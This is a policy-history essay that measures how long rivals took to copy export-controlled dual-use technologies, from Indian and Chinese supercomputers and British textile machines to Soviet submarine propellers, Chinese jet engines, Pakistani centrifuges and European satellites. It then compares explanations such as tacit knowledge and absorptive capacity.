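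In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold set in August 2000. An organisation in India on the US Entity List was openly advertising a computer design based on clustered workstations. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they covered individual machines, and a buyer could connect several that needed no licence.

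GAO's conclusion is right about theoretical speed, but MTOPS are a poor guide to what a cluster can do. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster was not necessarily equivalent to a supercomputer with the same rating, though it might come close on problems that divide easily.

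Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It identified many military applications, but few that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and still dependent on computers that exporting countries could control.

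### India, Cray and PARAM

By the usual account, the United States refused India's request for a Cray supercomputer in 1987 because the machine could also help design weapons. The Indian government responded in 1988 by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

India did receive a Cray X-MP for its weather bureau, though the safeguards kept other scientists from using it. Goodman and colleagues date its installation to 1986, while other accounts give 1988 or 1989. They also write that both the high price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them discouraged Indian buyers. India might therefore have built some parallel computers even without the controls.

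Indian engineers had done little of the work before the refusal. They had built a four-processor computer in 1986, but serious efforts began only in the late 1980s. C-DAC could finish in about three years because it did not have to make its own processors. It used transputers, openly sold British chips with built-in links for connecting to one another. For the PARAM 8600 of 1992, it added Intel's i860 processor.

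The PARAM 8000, with 256 transputers, had a theoretical peak of about 1 gigaflop, or a billion floating-point operations a second. Its speed on real programs is usually given as 0.1 to 0.2 gigaflops. The Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 0.16 gigaflops, and Cray's new C90 of 1991 had a peak of about 16. The PARAM 8600 reached a peak of 1.5 gigaflops with 64 processors. Buyers had installed more than 30 of C-DAC's machines by 1995, some of them in Canada, France and Germany. But adapting programs to run on many processors was still a major concern, and C-DAC employed over a hundred software developers.

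C-DAC built its 1991 PARAM machine with a transputer model released in 1987, and its 1992 machine with the i860, released in about 1989. India therefore took three to four years to turn each chip into a working parallel computer. Neither computer was near the frontier, so the contribution lag was longer than four years, but these machines do not show when it ended.

The delay to Indian science is easier to estimate. If researchers had been free to use a Cray from 1987, they would have had comparable computing power about four years earlier than they did. The delay was longer for problems that are hard to divide among processors, but it could not have lasted much beyond the mid-1990s. By 1995, according to Goodman and colleagues, an ordinary single-processor workstation matched a single-processor Cray of the late 1980s, so an Indian scientist who simply waited would have had that speed after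 seven or eight years.

### Intel's refused chips and Sunway TaihuLight

China was building supercomputers long before the best-known export refusal it faced. According to Goodman and colleagues, a military university in Changsha began the Galaxy-1 in 1978 as a counterpart to the Cray-1 and completed it in 1983, seven years after the Cray-1. The same university later built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which became the fastest computers in the world in 2010 and 2013. Both used mostly American processors. Tianhe-1A relied on Nvidia accelerators that had gone on sale in 2010, so Chinese engineers needed only months to reach the frontier when current chips were available.

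In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List, saying it believed their computers were used in nuclear weapons work. It also refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2. In June 2016 a computer in Wuxi, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with 40,960 processors designed in China.

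TaihuLight was well under way before the refusal, so the dates don't support some observers' conclusion that the refusal backfired by pushing China to make its own chips. Sixteen months is far too short to design a new processor, manufacture 40,000 of them and assemble the machine. The ShenWei line of processors behind TaihuLight dates from about 2006, and in 2011 a computer called Sunway BlueLight used some 8,700 of them to reach 0.8 petaflops. The Wuxi centre was also not among the four organisations listed in 2015. The refusal may, however, have strengthened political support for Chinese processors in later machines.

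The world ranking uses the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large set of equations and suits processors that calculate quickly but have slow memory. TaihuLight's processors were an extreme case. Each could perform about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. On other tasks the computer was much further from its peak:

| Task | Speed (petaflops) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
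| Theoretical peak | 125.4 | 100% |
| Linpack benchmark | 93.0 | 74% |
| Earthquake simulation, 2017 | 18.9 | 15% |
| Atmospheric simulation, 2016 | 7.95 | 6% |
| HPCG benchmark, June 2016 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

HPCG measures a computer's performance on problems that depend heavily on memory and communication, as many scientific simulations do. In June 2016 Tianhe-2, which used American chips from 2013, scored 0.58 petaflops on it, over 50 per cent more than TaihuLight. Yet both simulations in the table won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications. Chinese scientists had to rewrite their programs extensively to suit TaihuLight's unusual processor, but they got results that few other computers could have produced.

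TaihuLight has no contribution lag for the refused Intel chips, because it did not use them or any older version of them. It did depend on an older manufacturing process, which its designers never disclosed but outsiders generally assume was 28 nm. If so, the lag was at most about five years, because TSMC began volume production at 28 nm in 2011. Chips two or three manufacturing generations behind were enough for the world's fastest computer because the builders used 40,960 of them and accepted slow memory.

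Tianhe-2 is a better test of how much delay the refusal caused. Its owners had planned to upgrade it to about 100 petaflops at peak in 2015. After the refusal, the university used its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, which it presented in July 2015 and must have begun developing before the refusal. The upgraded computer entered the world ranking in June 2018 with a Linpack score of 61 petaflops. Intel's replacement chips were not widely available until 2016, so the original schedule would probably have slipped anyway. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by about two years. For most of that time, Chinese researchers who could adapt their programs were able to use TaihuLight.

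## How long were the lags in other dual-use technologies?

Few other dual-use technologies improve as quickly as computers, and an older generation of machine tool or jet engine can stay useful for decades. The time between acquiring such a technology and doing something important with it has also varied much more than it has for computers, from about one year for a spinning machine to more than twenty-five for a fighter engine.

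### British textile machinery

Critics of export controls often cite Britain's bans on exporting textile machines during the industrial revolution. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the bans "wholly unsuccessful" in preventing the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe.

Parliament restricted exports of stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine, in 1696. It banned the emigration of skilled workers in 1719, and in 1781 it extended the export ban to all textile machinery, including models and plans. Workers regained the right to leave in 1824, but machinery exports remained controlled until 1843. In *Industrial policy on the frontier*, Kelly and O'Rourke (2023) judge the bans unsuccessful. Smugglers could hide parts among permitted goods or bribe customs officers, and an artisan who left his tools behind looked like any other traveller.

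The spinning jenny, the simplest machine, spread fastest. James Hargreaves patented this hand-powered machine, which spun several threads at once, in 1770. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) reports that an immigrant named Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and built the first known jenny in Philadelphia that year or the next.

The water frame took much longer to replicate abroad. Richard Arkwright patented this water-powered machine in 1769, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*, and opened his first mill at Cromford in 1771. A German merchant opened a similar mill at Ratingen, near Düsseldorf, in 1783 or 1784. The first lasting American mill began operating at Pawtucket, Rhode Island, on 20 December 1790. The replication lag was therefore 12 or 13 years for Germany and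 19 for the United States, measured from the opening of the Cromford mill.

In 1789, the Pawtucket investors bought machines based on Arkwright's design but could not get them to work, according to the New England Historical Society. Samuel Slater, who had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill, then arrived, having memorized the details. He had passed as a farmer to get out of Britain, according to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, and workers who trained under him later helped spread the mills across New England. He needed about a year to get the first mill running, so the contribution lag was very short once the right person had arrived.

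Philadelphia had a similar problem with the spinning mule, a more complicated machine that Samuel Crompton invented in 1779. Someone shipped one there in 1783, but even Hague failed to assemble it. Jeremy concludes that a new technology had to come with a mechanic who understood it, while drawings and models were enough for later improvements. British experts who testified to Parliament in 1824 disagreed about this. London engineers thought the French could copy the machines from encyclopaedia drawings. Manchester manufacturers, who had more experience of building them, said a copyist needed a full-size example. One millwright said the French had obtained English machines but failed to make them work.

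France had tried hard to get machines and people. Its government employed John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, to recruit English workmen for several decades, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, cites evidence that the French government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and that three mechanics were making roller-spinning machines in France before 1785. Yet France had only about 900 spinning jennies in 1790, while Britain had about 18,000. In 1806, French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

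Juhász thinks the bans contributed to this gap by keeping the French from hiring enough people with practical experience. In a summary of her research, the American Economic Association (2017) writes that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating. But the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, suspects that the bans were too porous to have held France back, and notes that the best choice of machine also depends on local wages and prices.

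Juhász's main finding supports the sceptics, at least for the years after 1803. During the Napoleonic Wars, the blockade of British trade made it much harder to bring British yarn into northern France than into the south, and mechanised spinning grew most in the regions with the most protection. The British bans applied to all of France, so they can't explain that difference. French spinners at the time also blamed British competition. The history of the jenny also suggests that the bans weren't what held France back. If one immigrant could build a jenny in Philadelphia within about a year of arriving, French mechanics could surely have built more than 900 by 1790 if enough spinners had wanted them.

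Del Sozzo and colleagues are therefore right that the bans did not stop the technology from spreading, but the idle machines in Pawtucket and Philadelphia suggest that the ban on emigration delayed it. The ban probably accounts for only a few of the 19 years, because Americans spent eight of those years at war with Britain, and afterwards had little capital and plenty of cheap British cloth.

The bans also had some perverse effects. In May 1824, according to Hansard, a parliamentary committee reported that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving. After Parliament let workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines, skilled machine makers had a new reason to go. One MP complained in 1826 that they were leaving daily to build abroad the machines Britain would not export, while firms at home turned away £20,000 of orders (Hansard,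 *Exportation of Machinery*). Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, finds that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

### Machine tools and Soviet submarines

Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway disguised their sales to the Soviet Union as permitted exports. They supplied milling machines that could move in nine coordinated directions. A shipyard can use such machines to cut large, smoothly curved propeller blades, which make less noise. The United States had operated submarines designed to be quiet since 1961, when the USS *Thresher* entered service.

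The machines arrived in late 1983 and early 1984, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, though other accounts have the first shipments leaving Japan in December 1982. The National Academies write that the Soviet Union used them to mass-produce low-noise propellers, which made Soviet ships and submarines substantially harder for the United States to track. The first Akula-class submarine, much quieter than earlier Soviet types, entered service at the end of 1984. If the machines made it quieter, the contribution lag was one or two years.

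But Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was quieter than its predecessors, and designers began work on the Akula in the same decade. Much of a submarine's noise comes from its engines and pumps, and engineers have to decide how to isolate these from the hull long before a shipyard fits the propeller. A better propeller could have helped make the first Akula quiet, but could not have been the main reason.

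The Soviet navy also had help from John Walker, an American naval officer who passed secret documents and codes to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. American officials believed that this material had shown the Soviet navy how easily the United States could follow its submarines, which gave it a strong reason to make them quieter.

The date of access is uncertain. Norwegian police investigating Kongsberg in 1987 reported that companies in France and other West European countries had sold the Soviet Union large milling machines in the 1970s. If those machines could make similar propellers, the Toshiba sale added capacity rather than a new capability, and the contribution lag began several years earlier.

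The scandal broke during a bitter trade dispute between the United States and Japan, so American politicians had a motive to emphasise the damage. Some estimated that restoring the navy's advantage would cost tens of billions of dollars. In 1988 Congress passed a law barring companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

The National Academies had classified evidence and less reason to exaggerate, but their account is not entirely consistent. A footnote states the effect on propellers as fact, while the main text says only that the machines "may have removed key manufacturing bottlenecks". Their 1987 study had warned that American intelligence could only rarely be fairly certain that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military advance. It added that the evidence for such judgements mostly concerned equipment installed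 in factories, which is what Toshiba had sold. The machines probably helped the Soviet Union make more good propellers with less handwork, but there is much less reason to think that Soviet submarines would have stayed noisy without them.

### Jet engines

The core of a jet engine is the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor. It is the hottest part of the engine and the hardest to make, and the same core can power an airliner or a fighter. In the early 1970s General Electric wanted to build an airliner engine, the CFM56, with the French company Snecma, using the core of its B-1 bomber engine. The US government refused the export licence in 1972 but relented a year later, after President Nixon met President Pompidou of France, on terms that kept production of the core in the United States.

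China reportedly bought two CFM56 engines in about 1982, officially to test them as replacements for the engines of its British-built Trident airliners. It started work on the WS-10 fighter engine in the second half of the 1980s. Foreign analysts widely believe that Chinese engineers based the WS-10's core on the CFM56, but China has not confirmed this.

General Electric had meanwhile developed a fighter engine, the F110, from the same bomber core. It entered service in the F-16 in about 1986. The WS-10 entered regular service in the twin-engined J-11B in about 2009 or 2010, a replication lag of 23 or 24 years. If buying the CFM56 engines counts as access to the core, the contribution lag was 27 or 28 years.

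Even these figures are too low if the engine also has to be reliable. Reports from around 2010 claimed that some early WS-10s needed an overhaul after about 30 hours, compared with about 400 for the Russian engine they were meant to replace. The head of China's state aircraft company publicly complained about their quality. Around 2019 or 2020, China began fitting the WS-10 to production J-10s. This suggests the engine had become more reliable, because the J-10 has only one engine and an engine failure usually means losing the aircraft. By this standard, China took about 37 years after buying the CFM56s to put a reliable engine into service.

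China also had access to Russian engines, which makes the starting date doubtful. In 1992 it began receiving Su-27 fighters with the AL-31, which has about the same thrust as the WS-10. Chinese engineers could study, overhaul and fly the AL-31 for years, and they may have learned more from it than from two airliner engines. Counted from 1992, the lag to first regular service was 17 or 18 years. The AL-31 may also have reduced the pressure to finish the WS-10, since China could keep buying Russian engines.

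China obtained the Rolls-Royce Spey engine openly. In 1975 Britain agreed to license the military version, which the Royal Air Force had used since the late 1960s, and to provide drawings, training and help with testing. Chinese factories had assembled a few engines from British parts by 1980, but China did not approve a version made entirely from Chinese parts until 2003. The 28-year delay was partly because China had no aircraft ready for the engine and let the project lapse for some years. Still, even with a licence and full documentation, China took at least as long to produce the Spey domestically as it took to get from two purchased CFM56s to the WS-10.

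These dates make it hard to blame export controls for most of the delay. The United States and Europe stopped military sales to China after the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the embargo surely cut Chinese engineers off from advice on alloys and turbine blades. But those engineers had already been struggling with the Spey for more than a decade.

### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at much higher enrichment, nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together through a company called Urenco, and had pilot plants running within a few years.

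Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco from 1972 to 1975. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen design information and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers, and the government set up a laboratory for him in July 1976. According to Khan, the laboratory first enriched a small quantity of uranium in April 1978 and reached weapons grade in the early 1980s, though some American estimates put the latter in the mid-1980s. Measured from his return, the contribution lag was just over two years to the first enrichment and roughly 7 to 10 years to weapons-grade uranium.

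Pakistan had drawings, and its agents also bought equipment and materials from European companies. They often bought openly, because many of the items were not on any control list or were parts that companies could sell separately from the controlled machines. Governments tightened their lists as they discovered these purchases, which suggests that the same route would have taken longer a decade later.

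The theft may explain less of Pakistan's speed than it seems to. R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear engineer, thinks that outside help matters less than most governments assume. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that most of them succeeded, often with small teams, and that many did so without foreign assistance or controlled goods. If he is right, denying countries the technology can delay them only briefly, and whether they enrich uranium depends mostly on whether they want to.

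Brazil's experience supports his argument. Its navy started a centrifuge programme in about 1979 and, by its own account, first enriched uranium about three years later, in 1982. Pakistan, which had Urenco's designs, took a little over two years. Former employees of Urenco's German suppliers reportedly helped Brazil, but most accounts say this happened after it had first enriched uranium.

Stolen designs also did not guarantee quick progress. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings from Khan's network in 1987. It later told international inspectors that it had first tested centrifuges with uranium in 1999, 12 years after getting the drawings. It announced in 2006, after 19 years, that it had enriched uranium to the level of reactor fuel. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts from the same network starting in the late 1990s, but it had not enriched a significant amount of uranium when it gave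 up its programme in 2003.

Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether countries can build a centrifuge than on how soon they can run a plant full of them. His twenty countries include several with advanced engineering industries, such as Britain and Japan, and historians are more likely to know about a programme that succeeded than about one a government quietly dropped. Pakistan had a weaker industrial base than most of them, so it may have gained more than a year from the theft, especially in moving from a laboratory result to a working plant. Iran's slower progress with similar designs suggests Pakistan's political commitment and early access to European suppliers mattered at least as much as the drawings.

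### Communications satellites

American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites in the 1990s, and some went into orbit on cheap Chinese rockets. After two launch failures in 1995 and 1996, the manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped investigate the causes. Members of Congress feared that this advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress moved satellites and their parts to the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999, and the US government then stopped approving launches from China.

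The rule also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer could not launch a satellite from China if it contained even one controlled American part. Alcatel Space of France, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, decided to replace the American parts in one of its designs. European companies had been building satellites for years, so Alcatel did not have to learn how. The delay therefore measures how long a foreign supplier needs to substitute for the controlled parts, which is closest to a replication lag for the parts alone.

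Accounts differ on whether the first of the new satellites was Apstar 6, which Alcatel built and China launched in April 2005, or Chinasat 6B, which followed in July 2007. The substitution lag was thus six or eight years. It may have been longer, because the satellites contained more American parts than their maker had claimed. In 2013 the State Department penalised an American electronics company, Aeroflex, for unlicensed exports that included parts for satellites launched from China. Thales Alenia reportedly stopped offering the design around the same time.

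The controls clearly delayed Chinese customers. Chinasat 8, a large satellite that Loral had built for a Chinese operator, was nearly ready when the US government blocked its export. It stayed in storage in California until another company bought it and launched it on a European rocket in 2008. No Chinese rocket carried a large Western-built communications satellite between 1998 and 2005. China's first large domestic satellite, built on the DFH-4 design, reached orbit in October 2006 but failed to unfold its solar panels. For several years, Chinese operators had neither American satellites of this kind nor reliable domestic ones, although they could still use satellites that other countries launched.

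American manufacturers blamed the export rules for their loss of business. Industry figures put their share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at roughly 60 per cent in the late 1990s and 40 per cent in the mid-2000s. The timing is consistent with their claim, but demand for satellites also collapsed with the telecoms bust of 2000–2001, and a few large orders can change the shares a great deal from one year to the next. European governments had also wanted their own component suppliers before 1999. The American rules strengthened the case for funding them and probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

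Congress accepted much of the manufacturers' case. A January 2013 law allowed the president to move satellites off the weapons list, and most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China or launching them there remained.

### The five cases compared

Each lag in the table starts from the date in the column named in its label. The ranges reflect disagreements over dates or over what counts as a result.

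| Technology | Leader's date | Follower's access or refusal | First result that mattered | Lag | Dispute over attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered spinning (Britain to the United States) | 1771: Cromford mill | 1789: Slater emigrates despite the ban | 1790: Pawtucket mill | Replication (from leader's date): 19 years. Contribution (from access): about 1 year | Bans, or war, scarce capital and British competition |
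| Propeller milling (Japan and Norway to the Soviet Union) | 1961: quiet American submarines | 1982–84: Toshiba machines arrive | 1984: first Akula submarine | Contribution (from access): 1–2 years, if the machines mattered | Quieting began in the 1970s; Walker's spying; earlier European machines |
| Fighter engines (United States to China) | 1986: F110 in service | 1982: reported purchase of two CFM56s | 2009–10: WS-10 in regular service; 2019–20: reliable enough for the J-10 | Replication (from leader's date): 23–24 years. Contribution (from access): 27–28 years, or about 37 for a reliable engine | CFM56 or Russian AL-31; controls or weak manufacturing |
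| Gas centrifuges (Urenco to Pakistan) | Early 1970s: Urenco pilot plants | 1975: Khan returns with designs | 1978: first enrichment; early to mid-1980s: weapons-grade uranium | Contribution (from access): just over 2 years, or 7–10 for weapons-grade uranium | Stolen designs, or a small national team that could have managed alone |
| Communications satellites (European substitutes for American parts) | Before 1999: American parts in general use | 1999: tighter American controls | 2005 or 2007: European satellite launched from China | Substitution (from refusal): 6 or 8 years | Controls, the telecoms bust or existing European plans; some American parts remained |

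## What made some lags long and others short?

Economists find that technologies have come to spread between countries faster over time. Some political scientists argue that the best weapons have become harder to copy. The historical cases seem to support both views. Pakistan enriched uranium just over two years after Khan returned with stolen designs, while China put its own fighter engine into service more than 25 years after it reportedly bought two engines with a similar core. Part of the explanation is that using a technology, running the machines that make it and building those machines are different tasks.

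### Using a technology and making it

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The authors inferred the adoption dates from how much of each technology a country used over time. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends their method by separating when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it. In simplified form:

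usage in year t = intensity + F(t − year of invention − adoption lag)

Usage is on a logarithmic scale, and F is a curve that all countries share for a given technology. A longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down. If one country's telephone use follows the same curve as another's but starts 20 years later, its lag is 20 years longer. If they start together but one always has half as many telephones, they differ only in intensity.

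A later study for the UN's intellectual property agency, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covered 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones.

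The 45-year average is a poor guide to how fast a determined rival can adopt a technology, because it includes many poor countries that were not trying to adopt quickly. It also counts a country as an adopter even if it imports every unit, so adoption can get faster even while copying gets harder.

In China's computing industry, the length of the lag depended heavily on the task. Chinese engineers needed months to turn imported accelerators into the world's fastest supercomputer, but about seven years to make 7 nm chips with imported DUV machines. China's own EUV machine had not made a working chip by late 2025, six years after TSMC began volume production with EUV.

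Buying a production tool does not guarantee that anyone can run it. The investors in Pawtucket owned spinning machines that stood idle until Slater arrived. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, write that Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment but needed time to learn to use it. When Iraq was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, it had not yet solved all the problems of producing the material for a bomb.

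### Know-how that documents do not carry

Slater brought what sociologists call tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that has not been written down and perhaps cannot be, unlike explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and copied. People usually acquire tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it, or by trial and error.

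MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, includes a chapter with Spinardi based partly on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything designers knew and had failed. Others said that a new designer needed five years to become useful. Some of them were also resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that depend on testing. The record of how the bomb spread is better evidence:

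| Country | Start of development | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 |

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy it, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but it still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and their engineers struggled to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. But much of the time went into building an industry to produce plutonium, which would have taken a long time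 even with perfect instructions.

Britain's experience is harder to reconcile with the importance of tacit knowledge. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, and Britain too began by copying the American design. Even so, it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, and its first test came seven years after the American one, while the first Soviet test came four years after. Personal experience evidently mattered less than money and priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first test in every later country seems to have worked, which counts against their view because it implies that enough skill for a basic bomb can be rebuilt from scratch in a few years.

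Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that what is tacit changes over time. Ford's engineers published their assembly-line methods, which helped other companies adopt them. Knowledge can also be lost. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left.

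### Absorptive capacity and complexity

Instructions are of little use to a company that lacks the knowledge to follow them. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a company's ability to recognise, absorb and use outside knowledge its "absorptive capacity". This ability depends on what the company already knows, so doing its own research also makes it better at learning from others. A lack of absorptive capacity would explain why China took 28 years to make the Spey engine entirely from Chinese parts, despite having a licence, drawings and British training.

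Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying modern weapons requires far more absorptive capacity (the ability to use outside knowledge) than copying older ones did. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with others, so the number of potential problems grows faster than the number of parts. They also argue that the knowledge needed to solve these problems has become harder to write down and is now spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a spy or defector can supply only a fraction of what a copyist needs.

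Germany and China were both rising powers, but Germany caught up with a rival's new weapon much faster. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate. China commissioned its J-20 stealth fighter in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and the J-20 was still inferior in several respects. By then, Chinese hackers had taken about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft. Both aircraft took about twenty years to develop, so imitation saved China little time.

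It may have saved more money than the paper's estimate, which gives the J-20 a cost advantage of 14 to 20 per cent. The prices it cites, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30 per cent.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, disputes the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) because *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, which made it easier to copy than a stealth fighter. He also thinks that Gilli and Gilli neglect export controls and the arms trade. If controls kept China from buying what it needed, complexity can't explain the whole delay. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that tiny defects matter greatly in such aircraft. They argued that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engined fighter. This supports their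 point about difficulty, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from difficulty and how much from controls. Their evidence also ends in early 2019, around the time China began to trust its own engine in the single-engined J-10.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Few navies operate aircraft carriers well because carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. Horowitz considers particular pieces of hardware relatively easy to copy, but Gilli and Gilli disagree. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015), they had already criticised how he measures organisational demands. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's later article on China in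 *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

Gilli and Gilli's argument has limits for dual-use technology, as chipmaking shows. A chip factory is also extremely complex, yet China reduced its lag to two or three years around 2001 because foreign companies sold it the tools and trained its staff, whereas no one sold it a stealth fighter factory. Pakistan's centrifuges are an even stronger counterexample to their argument about absorptive capacity, because the country enriched uranium quickly with a weak industrial base.

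### Tools, materials and other suppliers

A rival may know exactly what to make and still lack the tools or materials. Gilli and Gilli write that the Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how American submarine propellers were made, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Controls on tools can hold back many products at once, but engineers can sometimes find another way to use older tools. The strongest counterexample is SMIC, which made 7 nm chips without EUV.

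Foreign suppliers can reduce that dependence. SMIC cancelled its order for an American mask-making machine and bought a Swedish one. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, written by Lewis for the USCC, a US congressional commission, attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign components and technology obtained through trade and espionage.

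But a foreign supplier can also remove the reason to make something at home. China could keep buying Russian fighter engines while its own engine was delayed. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that foreign availability shortens lags, at least if the aim is domestic production.

### Speed, quantity and money

How fast a technology improves does little to explain how long a rival takes to copy it. Fighter engines improved much more slowly than chips, and China still took over twenty years to match the American F110. The rate of progress is a better guide to how far behind the rival will be when it succeeds. When progress is fast, an older generation is less valuable by the time a rival has learned to use it. IBM, for example, introduced System/370 before the Soviet bloc had put its copies of System/360 into serial production.

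Quantity can make up for quality when a task divides into parts. The TaihuLight supercomputer used 40,960 processors, and a uranium enrichment plant can make up for weaker centrifuges by using more of them. But a fighter in flight can't make up for an unreliable engine with spares on the ground. Even when a task can be divided, more units may not be enough. India's PARAM 8000 used 256 processors but was still far behind Cray's newest machine.

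A state can also pay costs that a company would refuse. SMIC can sell 7 nm chips that would probably be too expensive in an open market, and Stalin's bomb project did not have to make a profit. Money helps most when engineers know roughly what to buy or build. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, according to Gilli and Gilli. Yet the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and by 2018 engineers reportedly had not found the main cause of its problems.

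### Testing the causes against the cases

The matrix below treats a lag of up to five years as short and anything longer as long. "Fits" means the cause correctly predicts whether the lag was short or long. For example, tacit knowledge fits the Soviet computer case because engineers had documents but little contact with IBM's staff, and the lag was long. "Against" means the cause predicts the opposite, and a dash means it was unimportant or its effect is unclear. Bold marks the case that counts most against each cause.

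| Case and lag | Tacit knowledge | Absorptive capacity | Tools and materials | Foreign availability | Moving frontier | Quantity for quality | Willingness to overpay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc's Ryad, 7–11 years | Fits | Fits | Fits | – | Fits | – | Against |
| Chinese chip factories around 2001, 2–3 years | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits | Against | – | Fits |
| SMIC at 7 nm, 5 years | – | Fits | **Against** | – | Against | Fits | Fits |
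| India's PARAM, not near the frontier by 1992 | – | Fits | Against | Against | Fits | **Against** | – |
| Sunway TaihuLight, at most about 5 years | – | Fits | – | – | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 4 years | **Against** | Fits | Against | Against | – | – | Fits |
| Water frame in the United States, 19 years | Fits | – | – | Fits | Against | – | Fits |
| Chinese fighter engine, 23–24 years | Fits | Fits | Fits | **Against** | **Against** | Fits | **Against** |
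| Pakistani centrifuges, just over 2 years | Fits | **Against** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| European satellites without American parts, 6 or 8 years | – | Against | Fits | Fits | – | – | – |

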